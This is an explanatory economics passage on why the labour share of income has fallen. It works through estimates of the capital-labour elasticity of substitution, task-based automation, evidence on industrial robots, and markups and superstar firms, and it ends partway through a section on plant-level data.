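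Labour share = (1 ÷ μθ) × [1 − α^σ × (A ÷ (μR))^(σ−1)]

| Change | Labour share if σ is above one | If σ is one | If σ is below one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital becomes cheaper (R falls) | Falls | Unchanged | Rises |
| Capital becomes more productive (A rises) | Falls | Unchanged | Rises |
| Production relies more on capital (α rises) | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Firms gain power over prices (μ rises) | Falls, unless σ is very high | Falls | Falls |
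| Firms gain power over wages (θ rises) | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Economists often treat the transfer of tasks from people to machines as a rise in α, so automation can lower the labour share whatever the value of σ.

Neither hourly pay nor B appears in the formula. If workers everywhere become 10% more productive, competition for them eventually raises their pay by about 10%. Labour then costs the same per unit of work, and firms have no reason to change how much capital they use per unit of output. Karabarbounis and Neiman conclude that income taxes and changes in people's willingness to work cannot explain a long-run fall in the share.

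Capital-augmenting technology could explain a fall in the labour share, but Karabarbounis calls this the hardest explanation to refute. Nobody can measure this technology directly, and better capital with σ above one produces the same fall as worse capital with σ below one. The cost of capital is easier to test because economists can observe most of its components.

### Why σ has to exceed one

Suppose a firm with no market power (μ = θ = 1) spends 35% of its income on capital and 65% on labour. If the cost of capital falls by 25% and nothing else changes, the formula multiplies capital's share by (1 ÷ 0.75)^(σ−1). With σ = 1.25, that factor is 1.075, so capital's share rises to 37.6% and labour's falls to 62.4%.

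| σ | Capital per unit of output | Capital's share | Labour share | Change in labour share, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +22% | 32.1% | 67.9% | +2.9 |
| 1 | +33% | 35.0% | 65.0% | 0 |
| 1.25 | +43% | 37.6% | 62.4% | −2.6 |

The firm uses more capital in every row. When σ is one, it uses a third more capital at three-quarters of the cost, so it spends the same on capital as before. When σ is 0.7, it spends less on capital because the increase in quantity is too small to offset the lower cost. Capital deepening therefore lowers the labour share only if σ exceeds one.

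The same condition applies if capital becomes more abundant because people save more. The extra capital lowers the return on each unit, so capital's share rises only if the return falls proportionally less than the ratio of capital to output rises. The French economist Thomas Piketty, who in 2014 attributed the decline in labour's share to this kind of saving, put σ between 1.3 and 1.6.

### Evidence from 58 countries

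The cost of using capital depends on the price of equipment, the interest rate and depreciation. Suppose a machine costs $1,000, the interest rate is 5%, and the machine wears out by 10% a year. If machine prices are steady, using it for a year costs $150. If machines become 25% cheaper and prices then hold steady, that cost also falls by 25%, to $112.50.

According to Karabarbounis, the price of computers and electronics in the United States fell by 52% between 2001 and 2021, after adjusting for quality, while food prices rose by 59% and the price of housing services by 72%. Interest rates and corporate taxes also fell in many countries, which reduced the cost of capital further.

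Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ by comparing countries. For each one they calculated the long-run trend in the labour share and in the price of investment goods relative to consumption goods, using at least 15 years of data. They then fitted a line across the countries:

(s ÷ (1 − s)) × growth of s = constant + (σ − 1) × growth of the investment price

Here s is the labour share, and the slope is σ − 1. If the share fell most in the countries where the price of investment goods fell most, the slope is positive and σ exceeds one. The constant captures any change common to all countries, so a worldwide fall in both series could not by itself produce a positive slope.

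"The Global Decline of the Labor Share" (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2014) estimates the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Its preferred estimate, based on 58 countries, is 1.25, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.11 to 1.38. Five alternative estimates, two of which compare the same industries across 14 rich countries, range from 1.17 to 1.49. Investment goods became about 25% cheaper relative to consumption goods after 1975. In the paper's model, this lowers the labour share by 2.6 percentage points, about half of the five-point global decline. The paper attributes the rest mainly to higher markups.

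In the model, cheaper investment goods make the average household much better off, while a rise in markups that lowers the labour share by the same amount makes it slightly worse off. But the model has only one kind of household, so it does not show whether people who live mainly on wages share in the gain.

Karabarbounis and Neiman tested several reasons the estimate might be too high. If countries with cheaper equipment also had faster growth in capital-augmenting technology, the estimated effect of equipment prices would include some of technology's effect. Correcting for this, with overall productivity growth as a stand-in for the technology, lowered their estimate of σ only to 1.20. Allowing for markups, or for differences in how easily capital replaces skilled and unskilled workers, also made little difference.

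The result is more sensitive to the choice of labour share. When Karabarbounis and Neiman use the whole-economy share instead of the corporate share, the relationship with investment prices is no longer statistically significant. They argue that the corporate figures are better measured and easier to compare, but Gutiérrez and Piton showed that many countries' corporate figures include housing and the unrecorded pay of the self-employed. These errors would bias σ only if they were related to investment prices, but the main evidence for a σ above one still depends on a disputed measure.

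### Objections to a high elasticity

Grossman and Oberfield point out that other influences on the labour share may change along with investment prices. Many countries import most of their equipment, so opening to trade makes capital cheaper while also changing the demand for workers in other ways.

They also object that investment goods were already getting cheaper between the 1950s and the 1970s, when the labour share was stable. Globally, the earlier price fall was too small to make this a strong objection. In Karabarbounis and Neiman's figures, the relative price fell by about 2% a decade from 1950 to 1980 and by nearly 10% a decade afterwards. With σ at 1.25 and capital's share at 35%, the earlier fall would have lowered the labour share by only about half a percentage point in thirty years. The objection is stronger for the United States, where equipment prices were already falling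 quickly.

The more serious problem is that most other estimates of σ are below one. Karabarbounis reports that a 2008 survey by Robert Chirinko puts the typical estimate at around 0.5. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* lists two studies, from 2004 and 2007, of American data over time, with estimates from 0.5 to 0.9, and a 2015 study by Berthold Herrendorf and colleagues with an estimate of 0.84 for the whole American economy.

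Studies of individual factories give even lower figures. Raval (2018) compared American manufacturing plants in areas with different wages and put σ at 0.3 to 0.5. At these values, plants in high-wage areas spend more on labour relative to capital than plants in low-wage areas do. The ratio would be the same in both if σ were one, and lower in high-wage areas if σ were above one.

Karabarbounis gives several reasons to expect these methods to underestimate σ. Many of the methods measure changes over a few years, before firms have replaced their equipment, and errors in measuring the cost of labour and capital also push estimates down. He also objects to using wages, because they tend to be higher where workers are more productive. That is a real problem, but it pulls estimates towards one from either side, so it cannot explain an estimate of 0.5 if the true figure is 1.25. Suppose wages in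 one city are 10% higher only because its workers produce 10% more. Labour there costs no more per unit of work, so plants split their spending between labour and capital as they do elsewhere, and a researcher would conclude that σ is one, whatever its true value.

His argument about adding up firms is more persuasive. Consider an industry where some firms use only labour and others use only machines. No firm can substitute one for the other, so a study of individual firms would find no substitution. Suppose each group has half the sales and machine-made goods become 25% cheaper. If customers respond by buying 78% more of them relative to hand-made goods, sales of machine-made goods become a third larger than sales of hand-made goods (1.78 × 0.75 = 1.33). Labour's share of the industry's income drops from 50% to 43%. The industry therefore behaves as if σ were two.

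Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, measure this effect by adding up the responses of individual plants. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is between 0.3 and 0.7 at the plant level. The combined elasticity, which allows for customers moving between plants, is still well below one. Their estimates cover only manufacturing, so they leave out substitution elsewhere in the economy.

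### Glover and Short's re-estimate

Glover and Short (2019), in *Can Capital Deepening Explain the Global Decline in Labor's Share?*, used Karabarbounis and Neiman's public data and cross-country method but measured the cost of capital differently. Karabarbounis and Neiman had assumed that this cost moves one-for-one with the price of investment goods. That holds in the long run, once prices have settled, but not while prices are still falling.

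In the earlier example, the machine cost $150 a year to use when its price was steady. If a new machine will cost 2% less next year, the owner loses more resale value, which raises the cost to $168 ($1,000 plus $50 of interest, minus the $882 the worn machine will then be worth). When cheaper equipment makes a country richer, people also expect to consume more later and need a higher return to keep saving. The interest rate comes down only as consumption growth slows.

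The cost of capital can therefore keep falling after equipment prices stop falling. If σ is slightly above one, the labour share keeps falling too. A researcher who looks only at prices will then greatly overestimate σ, because the share falls while prices hardly change. Glover and Short correct for this by adding consumption growth to their measure.

Their average estimate of σ is 0.973, and most of their estimates are statistically indistinguishable from one. At the average estimate, in the example with a 65% labour share, a 25% fall in the cost of capital would raise the share by 0.3 percentage points. They also cite a 2008 study that used differences in corporate tax rates between countries and found σ close to one.

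However, the omitted term cannot explain the whole disagreement. According to Glover and Short, leaving it out moves the estimate of σ further from one but not across it. In their main sample, σ is below one with the term and even lower without it. Part of the gap between 0.973 and 1.25 must therefore come from the choice of countries and data, and Grossman and Oberfield describe the result as sensitive to those choices. Consumption data may also add errors. Glover and Short use investment prices to filter out some of the noise, and they find similar results when they repeat the analysis for richer countries with better statistics.

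### Equipment, buildings and what people buy

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) is the strongest defence of a high σ. Hubmer compares different goods within the United States, separating equipment and software, which have become much cheaper, from buildings, whose prices have been fairly stable. The fall in equipment prices matters more for goods that rely heavily on machines, so if σ exceeds one, the labour share should have fallen most for those goods, and Hubmer finds that it did.

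In the 2018 working version, he calculates labour shares for 373 goods at five-year intervals from 1982 to 2007. Each share covers the whole chain of production, so if a car maker hires an outside company to clean its factories, the cleaners' pay still counts towards the labour share of a car. His estimate of σ is around 1.4, according to Karabarbounis. Allowing for rising markups barely changes the estimate, because the rises were largely unrelated to how much equipment a good requires.

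Hubmer also offers an explanation for the stable labour share before 1980. Richer households spend a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. What a household at the 90th percentile of income buys has a labour share six to eight percentage points higher than what a household at the 10th percentile buys. As incomes grow, spending therefore shifts towards labour-intensive goods and services. Suppose people spend half their money on groceries, with a labour share of 50%, and half on personal services, with a labour share of 70%, so that the average is 60%. If they become richer and spend 60% of their money on services, the average rises to 62%.

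In Hubmer's account, this income effect offset the effect of cheaper equipment until the early 1980s. Equipment prices fell relative to consumer prices by about 3.3% a year until 1982 and about 6.3% a year afterwards, and substitution became the stronger effect. This answers the objection about falling prices before 1980, at least for the United States.

Hubmer's main model implies that investment should have risen from 21% to 26% of private spending, but the actual share shows no trend. When he makes the model match the investment data, the predicted fall in the labour share is about 30% smaller. Grossman and Oberfield also point out that Hubmer assumes firms first combine equipment with buildings and then choose between that bundle and labour. If firms instead combine equipment with labour and then add buildings, the same pattern across goods could arise even if σ for the economy as a whole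 were below one.

The following table applies the main economy-wide estimates to the earlier example, a 25% fall in the cost of capital with a labour share of 65%.

| Estimate | Based on | σ | Change in labour share, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirinko's survey | Mostly changes within a country or industry | About 0.5 | +4.7 |
| Herrendorf and colleagues | The American economy | 0.84 | +1.6 |
| Glover and Short | Trends across countries | 0.97 | +0.3 |
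| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Trends across countries | 1.25 | −2.6 |
| Hubmer | Different goods in the United States | About 1.4 | −4.3 |

Most of the evidence favours a σ at or below one, so cheaper capital alone probably explains less than half of the global decline, and perhaps none of it. The studies by Karabarbounis and Neiman and by Hubmer look at changes over decades, the right horizon for a long-run trend, but Glover and Short do not find a σ above one over the same horizon.

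### Slower growth and lower interest rates

Another explanation, which does not require σ above one, is slow productivity growth. In the model by Grossman, Helpman and colleagues (*The productivity slowdown and the declining labor share*, 2017), people choose how much education to get. When growth slows, interest rates fall by even more, so future earnings are worth more today and people study longer. Education raises the productivity of capital more than that of an hour of unskilled work, which increases the demand for capital. If σ is below one, capital's share of income then rises.

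In the model, which uses American data from the early postwar decades, a fall of one percentage point in the growth of income per person accounts for half to all of the decline in the American labour share. But this result compares two long-run states of the economy, and does not by itself explain why most of the decline came between 2001 and 2010. The model also implies that a lasting recovery in productivity growth would raise the labour share.

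Sophia Cho and New York Fed president John Williams tested a related idea in Liberty Street Economics' *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026) by comparing the labour share with the natural rate of interest, the inflation-adjusted rate at which the economy runs at its normal level with stable inflation. Economists have to estimate this rate from other data because it can't be observed. US estimates ranged between 2.5% and 4% from 1970 to 2000 and have since fallen to about 1%. Over the same period, the official labour share dropped from 60–65% to about 55%.

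In their equation, the labour share's long-run level depends on the natural rate, and the actual share closes about 22% of the gap to that level each quarter. A natural rate one percentage point lower goes with a labour share about 2.5 points lower. The relationship is similar when they end the data in 2005 or 2015, so it does not depend on the sharp fall in the share after the financial crisis. It is also similar when they allow for a separate downward trend.

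A fall in the natural rate from 3.25%, the middle of its old range, to 1% would be associated with a drop of about 5.6 points in the labour share, roughly three-quarters of the decline. Cheaper borrowing cannot explain a drop that large through substitution alone. With 10% depreciation, the same fall in interest rates would lower the cost of capital by about 17%. If capital's share is 35%, the labour share would then fall by 1.7 points with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1.25, and rise by 1.9 points with a σ of 0.7.

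Cho and Williams suggest instead that common causes, such as slower productivity growth and longer lives, lowered both the labour share and the natural rate of interest. Their evidence only partly supports the growth explanation. They find a strong long-run relationship between the labour share and the natural rate as a whole, but not a similarly strong one with the part that reflects the economy's trend growth. Both series also had one large fall after 2000, which is weak evidence of a lasting connection.

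## Automation of tasks

Automation can lower the labour share even if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one or less, as most estimates suggest, because it changes what machines can do.

New capital is automation when it moves a task from people to machines. A driverless forklift automates a warehouse driver's work, while a more powerful forklift lets the driver move more pallets but still needs someone to drive it. Karabarbounis points out that, in standard models, capital that becomes more productive raises wages, while automation can lower them.

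### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, gives the best-known account of automation. It treats production as a set of tasks, such as welding, packing, checking invoices and serving customers. Machines can do some of these tasks, and only people can do the rest.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each of which receives 1% of all spending, and spending on a task stays the same when the task becomes cheaper. If people do 60 of the tasks, the labour share is 60%.

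Engineers then develop machines that can do five of the 60 tasks at lower cost. People now do 55 tasks, and the labour share falls to 55%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. The effect is on tasks rather than jobs, so the labour share falls even if every displaced worker finds other work.

Because the machines are cheaper, the economy can also produce more, which raises the demand for people in the 55 tasks they still do. This is called the productivity effect. Average pay equals the labour share times output, divided by the number of workers. If the number of workers stays the same, average pay falls unless output rises by at least 60 ÷ 55 − 1, or about 9%.

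Whether output rises that much depends on how much the machines save and on how many of them firms can get. Suppose a machine does each of the five tasks for 20% less than a person. The table shows output and incomes in two cases. In the first, the amount of capital stays the same. In the second, firms add capital until its return is back at the original level, which takes 25% more capital.

| | Before | After, same capital | After, 25% more capital |
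|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 100.6 | 111.3 |
| Labour share | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| Total pay | 60 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 45.3 | 50.1 |

If the amount of capital stays the same, firms have to spread their machines over 45 tasks instead of 40, so output hardly grows and pay falls by 8%. With 25% more capital, output grows by 11% and pay rises by 2%. The labour share is 55% in both cases. The last column is the natural case for a small country that can borrow abroad. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models AI as an increase in the number of tasks that capital can do, and assumes that firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price.

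Pay rises little when the machines are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. If the machines in the example saved 2% instead of 20%, pay would rise by only 0.2%, even after firms had added all the capital they wanted.

New tasks can raise the labour share again. Suppose three new tasks that only people can do, such as maintaining the driverless forklifts, replace three older tasks that machines did. People now do 58 tasks, the labour share rises to 58%, and output has to be only 3.4% higher than at the start for average pay to recover. This reinstatement effect always raises the labour share, so the share can stay constant for decades while machines take over tasks, as long as new tasks for people appear at the same rate. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a simulation of widespread AI use, the labour share settles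 near 40% if no new tasks appear and near 60% if new tasks fully offset automation.

### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

No statistical agency counts tasks, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in tasks from American industry data. They took the change in each industry's labour share and subtracted the part that changes in wages and the cost of capital would explain, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.8. They attributed the rest to changes in tasks, counting a fall over about five years as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

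| Effect on US demand for labour, % a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Both together | −0.01 | −0.35 |

For forty years after the Second World War, the displacement and reinstatement effects almost exactly offset each other. After 1987 displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, and reinstatement slowed. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the weak employment growth of the later period to these two changes and to slower productivity growth.

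A loss of 0.35% a year adds up to about 10% over thirty years, enough to lower a labour share of 62% to 56%. But this is weak evidence that automation caused the decline, because Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated displacement from the labour share itself. Anything else that lowered an industry's labour share, such as higher markups, weaker unions or moving work abroad, also counts as displacement in their figures. The method also misses automation and the creation of new tasks when they offset each other, because the industry's labour share doesn't change.

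Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work on wages, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), has the same difficulty. They grouped American workers by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated that a group had lost many tasks if it did a lot of routine work in industries where the labour share had fallen sharply. They concluded that between 50% and 70% of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades came from falling relative pay among groups that specialised in routine work in rapidly automating industries. Karabarbounis notes that this approach uses the labour share as a proxy for displacement. It can show which workers lost most when the share fell, but it needs separate evidence that automation was the reason. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore also used only the part of each industry's decline associated with the adoption of robots, specialised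 machinery and software, and found similar results.

### Industrial robots

Robots provide a more independent test because an industry body, the International Federation of Robotics, counts them. It defines robots as machines that need no operator and can be reprogrammed for several tasks, such as welding, painting and packaging, which excludes looms and elevators. Between 1993 and 2007, the number of robots in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold. In the United States, the increase was about one robot per thousand workers.

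In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 19 American industries. An American industry might buy robots because of its own problems, such as poor labour relations, so they measured the spread of robots in the same industry in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in adopting them. They also allowed for competition from Chinese imports and for the separate decline of textiles, paper and printing.

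Between 1992 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in an industry's labour share, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.3. Value added grew faster in industries that adopted more robots, as the productivity effect would predict. Other common explanations fit the pattern less well. Within manufacturing, the industries that adopted the most robots tended to face smaller increases in Chinese imports, and their computers and total capital grew little more than those of other industries.

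Manufacturing gained about seven robots per thousand workers, which at this rate would lower its labour share by 5.6 points. That is a large part of the 11.6-point fall that Karabarbounis found in manufacturing over a somewhat different period. But manufacturing is only about a seventh of the economy, so robots alone would lower the national labour share by about 0.8 points, a small part of its decline.

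Acemoglu and Restrepo also studied how robots affected pay and employment in 722 commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. They measured each area's exposure to robots by multiplying the share of its jobs in each industry by the number of robots the industry had added per thousand workers, then summing across industries. An area with 10% of its jobs in an industry that added 20 robots per thousand workers, and no jobs in other industries that used robots, has an exposure of two.

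Between 1990 and 2007, each unit of exposure to robots reduced the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, relative to areas with no exposure. Cheaper goods from the exposed areas benefit people elsewhere, so the national effects are smaller, at 0.2 points and 0.42%, or about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. The exposed areas had not been on a different path between 1970 and 1990, and the results do not depend on the car industry, which uses more robots than any other.

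These losses resemble the middle column of the earlier table, where the productivity effect is too small to offset displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no similar losses in areas where industries had invested heavily in computers or in capital generally, which supports their distinction between automation and having more capital. Grossman and Oberfield are less sure that robots are a separate kind of capital. Earlier machines also replaced less skilled workers, and if people respond by gaining more skills that complement the machines, the labour share need not fall in the long run.

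Germany has local labour share figures, which the United States does not publish for its commuting zones. According to Grossman and Oberfield, Wolfgang Dauth and his co-authors found that German areas with more exposure to robots lost factory jobs but gained enough service jobs that total employment did not fall. The labour share in these areas still fell relative to other areas.

The theory fits Europe as a whole less well. Western Europe added 1.6 robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, more than the United States, yet its manufacturing labour share held up much better. Perhaps new tasks or strong wage growth offset the displacement.

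### Firms that automate

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers from 2010 to 2015 to study what happens when a firm buys industrial robots. Only 598 of them did so in that period, but these firms employed a fifth of all manufacturing workers.

Value added at the firms that bought robots grew by about 20% more than at other firms in the same industry and local area that had started with similar employment and productivity. Hours worked grew by 11% more and hourly pay by 1% more. Because total pay grew less than value added, the labour share at the robot buyers fell by 4.3 percentage points relative to the other firms. The fall is 2.7 points when larger firms are given more weight.

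Robots seem to create jobs in these figures, but competitors of the firms that bought them lost jobs. When robot-buying firms' share of a competitor's market rose by 10 percentage points, the competitor's employment fell by 2.5%, while its labour share did not change. Across an industry, a 20-point rise in robot adoption, the sample average, was associated with a 3.2% fall in employment. That estimate excludes any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

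The labour share of French manufacturing fell by 0.93 percentage points over the five years, although the unweighted average across firms rose by 2.4 points. The total fell because large firms' labour shares fell relative to those of small firms, and robot buyers account for about four-fifths of this relative fall. These buyers were already large and grew further as their labour shares fell. Acemoglu and colleagues found that they had not started with lower labour shares than other firms, so the fall did not come simply from the growth of firms whose labour shares were already low.

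As Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, a firm may buy robots because it expects to grow, in which case some of the difference between buyers and other firms would have appeared anyway. Grossman and Oberfield describe a separate study of French robot importers, in which Alessandra Bonfiglioli and co-authors try to avoid this problem by using the proportion of a firm's tasks that robots could replace before it bought any. Using this measure, they find that robots reduced employment overall and added little to sales.

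In Denmark, Anders Humlum found that firms that bought robots raised their total pay, but their sales rose more, and they replaced production workers with technical staff. Spanish firms that bought robots also hired more people, but labour made up a smaller share of their costs. In the United States, Emin Dinlersoz and Zoltan Wolf used a 1991 government survey of manufacturing technology and found that the plants that had already invested most in automation had larger falls in their labour shares over the next five to ten years, though they paid their production workers more.

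These firm studies are the best evidence that automation lowers the labour share of the business that adopts it. They are weaker evidence about the national share, partly because only a small minority of firms buy robots and partly because effects on individual firms may not add up to the effect on the economy.

### Automation and slow productivity growth

Faster automation after 1987 might be expected to have raised productivity growth, but total factor productivity, which measures output relative to combined capital and labour, grew much faster in the 1950s and 1960s, when the labour share was high. Grossman and Oberfield warn that this does not rule out technology as a cause of the labour share's decline. They cite research showing that a one-off improvement in information technology can lead to a later slowdown in productivity.

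In the task model, slow productivity growth is compatible with faster automation. At a labour share of 60%, displacement of 0.70% a year moves about 0.4 of the 100 tasks to machines each year. If machines are 20% cheaper than people, this saves less than 0.1% of total costs a year. Raising displacement from 0.48% to 0.70% a year therefore adds less than 0.03 points to annual productivity growth, which is too small to detect in the national figures. Slow productivity growth does limit how much workers can have gained, because large savings should have shown up in productivity, and small savings would have left little extra output from which to raise pay.

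Some economists have used productivity growth to measure automation. Grossman and Oberfield report that David Autor and Anna Salomons compared industries in 19 countries between 1970 and 2007 and found that the labour share fell more in industries with faster productivity growth. They estimated that the direct effect lowered the aggregate labour share by 5.2% of its initial value. Including effects on suppliers and customers, changes in what people bought and movement between industries, they estimated a total fall of about 10%, or seven percentage points from an initial share of 67%.

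That would be enough to explain the whole decline, but productivity can also rise because of better management, better-trained workers or better materials. Autor and Salomons acknowledge that their method cannot separate these from automation. Comparing industries also leaves out economy-wide changes in wages, which could offset much of the effect.

Grossman and Oberfield object more broadly to naming automation as the cause. Economists sometimes use the word to mean new technology and sometimes just the use of more machines. Firms choose how many machines to use, so the second kind of automation must itself have a cause. Acemoglu and Restrepo, for example, attribute the faster adoption of robots in the five European countries largely to faster population ageing. If a shortage of middle-aged workers leads firms to buy robots, both demography and technology contribute to the resulting fall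 in the labour share.

### A lower share with higher pay

Automation can lower the labour share while raising average pay, as the last column of the earlier table shows. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that it usually has. A lower share reduces pay, but the technology that lowers the share can also raise output, which increases pay. Pay is highest where a further 1% fall in the share would raise output per hour by 1%. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling capital and labour doubles output, this pay-maximising share depends only on capital per hour worked. Automating tasks is more useful when there is more capital to perform them.

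They then applied a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution to data from the United States, Japan and ten European countries. In all twelve countries, the labour share was above the level that would maximise pay. For the United States, they estimated that a 1% fall in the share raises average pay by about 2.4%. By this estimate, the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries, the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimated that this reduced wage growth by about 6%.

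The general result is sound, but the estimates rest on a questionable assumption. They hold total factor productivity fixed while the labour share changes, and in their production function the effect of doing so depends on the units in which capital and labour are measured. If the elasticity of substitution is one, close to their American estimate of 0.92, the formula is

Rise in pay from a 1% fall in the labour share ≈ labour share × ln(capital per hour) − 1

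where ln is the natural logarithm and the result is in percent. With a labour share of 62% and $180 of capital for each hour worked in a year, the answer is 0.62 × 5.19 − 1 = 2.2%, close to their estimate. Measured in minutes, the same economy has $3 of capital for each minute worked. The answer becomes 0.62 × 1.10 − 1 = −0.3%, so a falling share would now reduce pay. Nothing about the economy has changed. The formula implies that the labour share has no effect on output when there is exactly one dollar of capital per unit of labour, and neither a dollar per hour nor a dollar per minute has any special significance.

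The 16% figure is therefore weak evidence, although the outcome it illustrates is possible. The example with 100 tasks avoids the problem by comparing what a machine and a person cost for the same task. In that example, pay rises when firms can add enough capital and falls when they cannot, which agrees with Autor and Kausik's emphasis on capital per hour. The robot studies found lower wages in the American areas that robots affected most.

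Autor and Kausik also stress that wages may fall in some sectors even when average pay rises, and that inequality will rise if few workers own capital. They contrast most mineral-rich countries, where a small elite often controls the income, with Norway, which puts its oil revenue into a public fund. Their argument applies only when the labour share falls because of new technology or, if the elasticity is above one, because of more capital. If firms instead lower it by using market power to raise prices or hold down pay, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall with no offsetting gain in productivity.

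## Dominant firms, markups and profits

A firm can lower its labour share without any new technology by charging more for what it sells. Economists measure this with the markup, the price of a product divided by the cost of producing one more unit. When markups rise, a smaller part of each sale pays for the labour and equipment used to make the product.

### What a higher markup does

Suppose a firm spends $10 to make each unit of its product, $6.60 on labour and $3.40 on the use of capital. It then raises its price from $11 to $12, which increases the markup from 1.1 to 1.2.

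| Percent of the price | Price $11 | Price $12 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| Capital | 30.9 | 28.3 |
| Economic profit | 9.1 | 16.7 |

Economic profit is what remains after a firm has covered all its costs, including what its capital could have earned elsewhere, so it is smaller than the profit in company accounts. Production and hourly pay are the same in both columns, but an hour's pay now buys about 8% less of the product.

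Rising markups reduce capital's share of income by the same proportion as labour's, whereas automation moves income from labour to capital. One test of the markup explanation is therefore whether capital's share has fallen too.

A higher markup does not always mean higher profit, because part of it may pay for fixed costs such as design, software or advertising. If these add $0.80 to the cost of each unit, economic profit at a price of $12 is $1.20, or 10% of the price. If the whole $0.80 goes to designers and programmers, labour's share is 61.7%, higher than at a price of $11.

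### Superstar firms

In the best-known account of how markups lowered the labour share, no firm has to raise its own markup. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that some firms are much more efficient than others. In its model, the efficient firms charge less and sell more, but their costs are so low that they still have higher markups, and therefore lower labour shares, than their rivals.

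Suppose customers then become more sensitive to price, perhaps because they can compare prices online or buy from abroad. Sales move to the efficient firms, which the economists call superstars. Tougher competition also forces every firm to trim its markup, which raises its labour share. In an invented industry, the two effects might look like this:

| | Ordinary firms | Superstars | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
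| Share of value added, before | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Share of value added, after | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Labour share, before | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| Labour share, after | 66% | 46% | 56% |

The industry's labour share falls by four points even though every firm's has risen. In the model, the two effects cancel if productivity follows the Pareto distribution, a standard pattern in which a few firms are far ahead of the rest. The labour share falls only if productivity is more unequal than that.

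Autor and colleagues tested the idea using 1982 to 2012 data from the US Economic Census, a survey of businesses conducted every five years. They covered 676 industries in six sectors that account for about 80% of employment and GDP. The census records value added only for manufacturing, so for the other sectors they divided payroll by sales instead. An advantage of this ratio is that counting software as investment does not affect sales, so it cannot have caused the ratio to fall.

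In all six sectors, larger firms spent a smaller share of their sales on payroll, and sales became more concentrated. The table shows the 20 largest firms' share of sales in each industry, averaged across industries. The last column shows how much more payroll fell, as a percentage of sales, in industries where the 20 largest firms' share rose by ten points more.

| Sector | Top 20 firms' share of sales, % | Average rise every five years, points | Payroll-to-sales ratio, for a ten-point rise in concentration |
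|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 72.3 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Retail trade | 38.0 | 2.7 | −0.8 |
| Wholesale trade | 47.9 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Services | 24.6 | 1.0 | −1.3 |
| Utilities and transport | 61.4 | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| Finance | 57.8 | 3.3 | −2.5 |

The link between rising concentration and a falling labour share is statistically significant in every sector. In manufacturing, it remains after adjusting for imports, each industry's initial use of capital and each industry's own trend. It disappears when Autor and colleagues measure concentration by employment instead of sales. That fits their account, since a superstar firm can capture a large share of a market with few workers. The leading firms also became more specialised. The largest firm in a typical industry operated in 13 other industries in 1982 and in fewer than nine by 2012, so companies like Amazon that spread across many markets are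 exceptions.

The link between concentration and the labour share is reliable but too small to explain the decline alone. In manufacturing, the top 20 firms' share of sales rose by 0.87 percentage points every five years. Each extra point was associated with a fall of about 0.23 points in payroll's share of value added, which implies a fall of 0.2 points every five years, compared with an actual fall of 2.2. Concentration may be a poor measure of how much activity moved to superstar firms, but on these figures it directly accounts for less than a tenth of manufacturing's decline. The timing also fits only loosely. Concentration has risen since the early 1980s, but payroll rose relative to sales between 1997 and 2002 in every sector except manufacturing.

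Autor and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from following individual firms. They find that the labour share fell largely because sales and value added moved between firms, while the unweighted average firm's labour share fell much less. Most of this movement was within industries, which fits with almost all of the decline occurring there, even if the typical business has not changed how it divides its income.

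### The typical plant and the total

Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, found the same contrast in American factories. Using census records with about 1.7 million observations of individual plants, they calculated that the labour share of manufacturing fell from 61% in 1967 to 41% in 2012, while the median plant's share rose by more than three percentage points.

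The two figures diverge because output became concentrated in plants with low labour shares, while the distribution of employment changed little. In 1967 plants with labour shares between 50% and 80% produced most of manufacturing's value added. By 2012 half of it came from plants with labour shares below 32%. Movement between industries or regions played essentially no part.

Kehrig and Vincent then asked how so much output came to be in low-share plants. Large plants might have cut their labour shares, or plants with low shares might have grown. A plant might also have done both at once. In this invented industry, only the last of these happens:

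| | Plant A | Plant B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added, before | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Pay, before | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Value added, after | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Pay, after | 32 | 16 | 48 |

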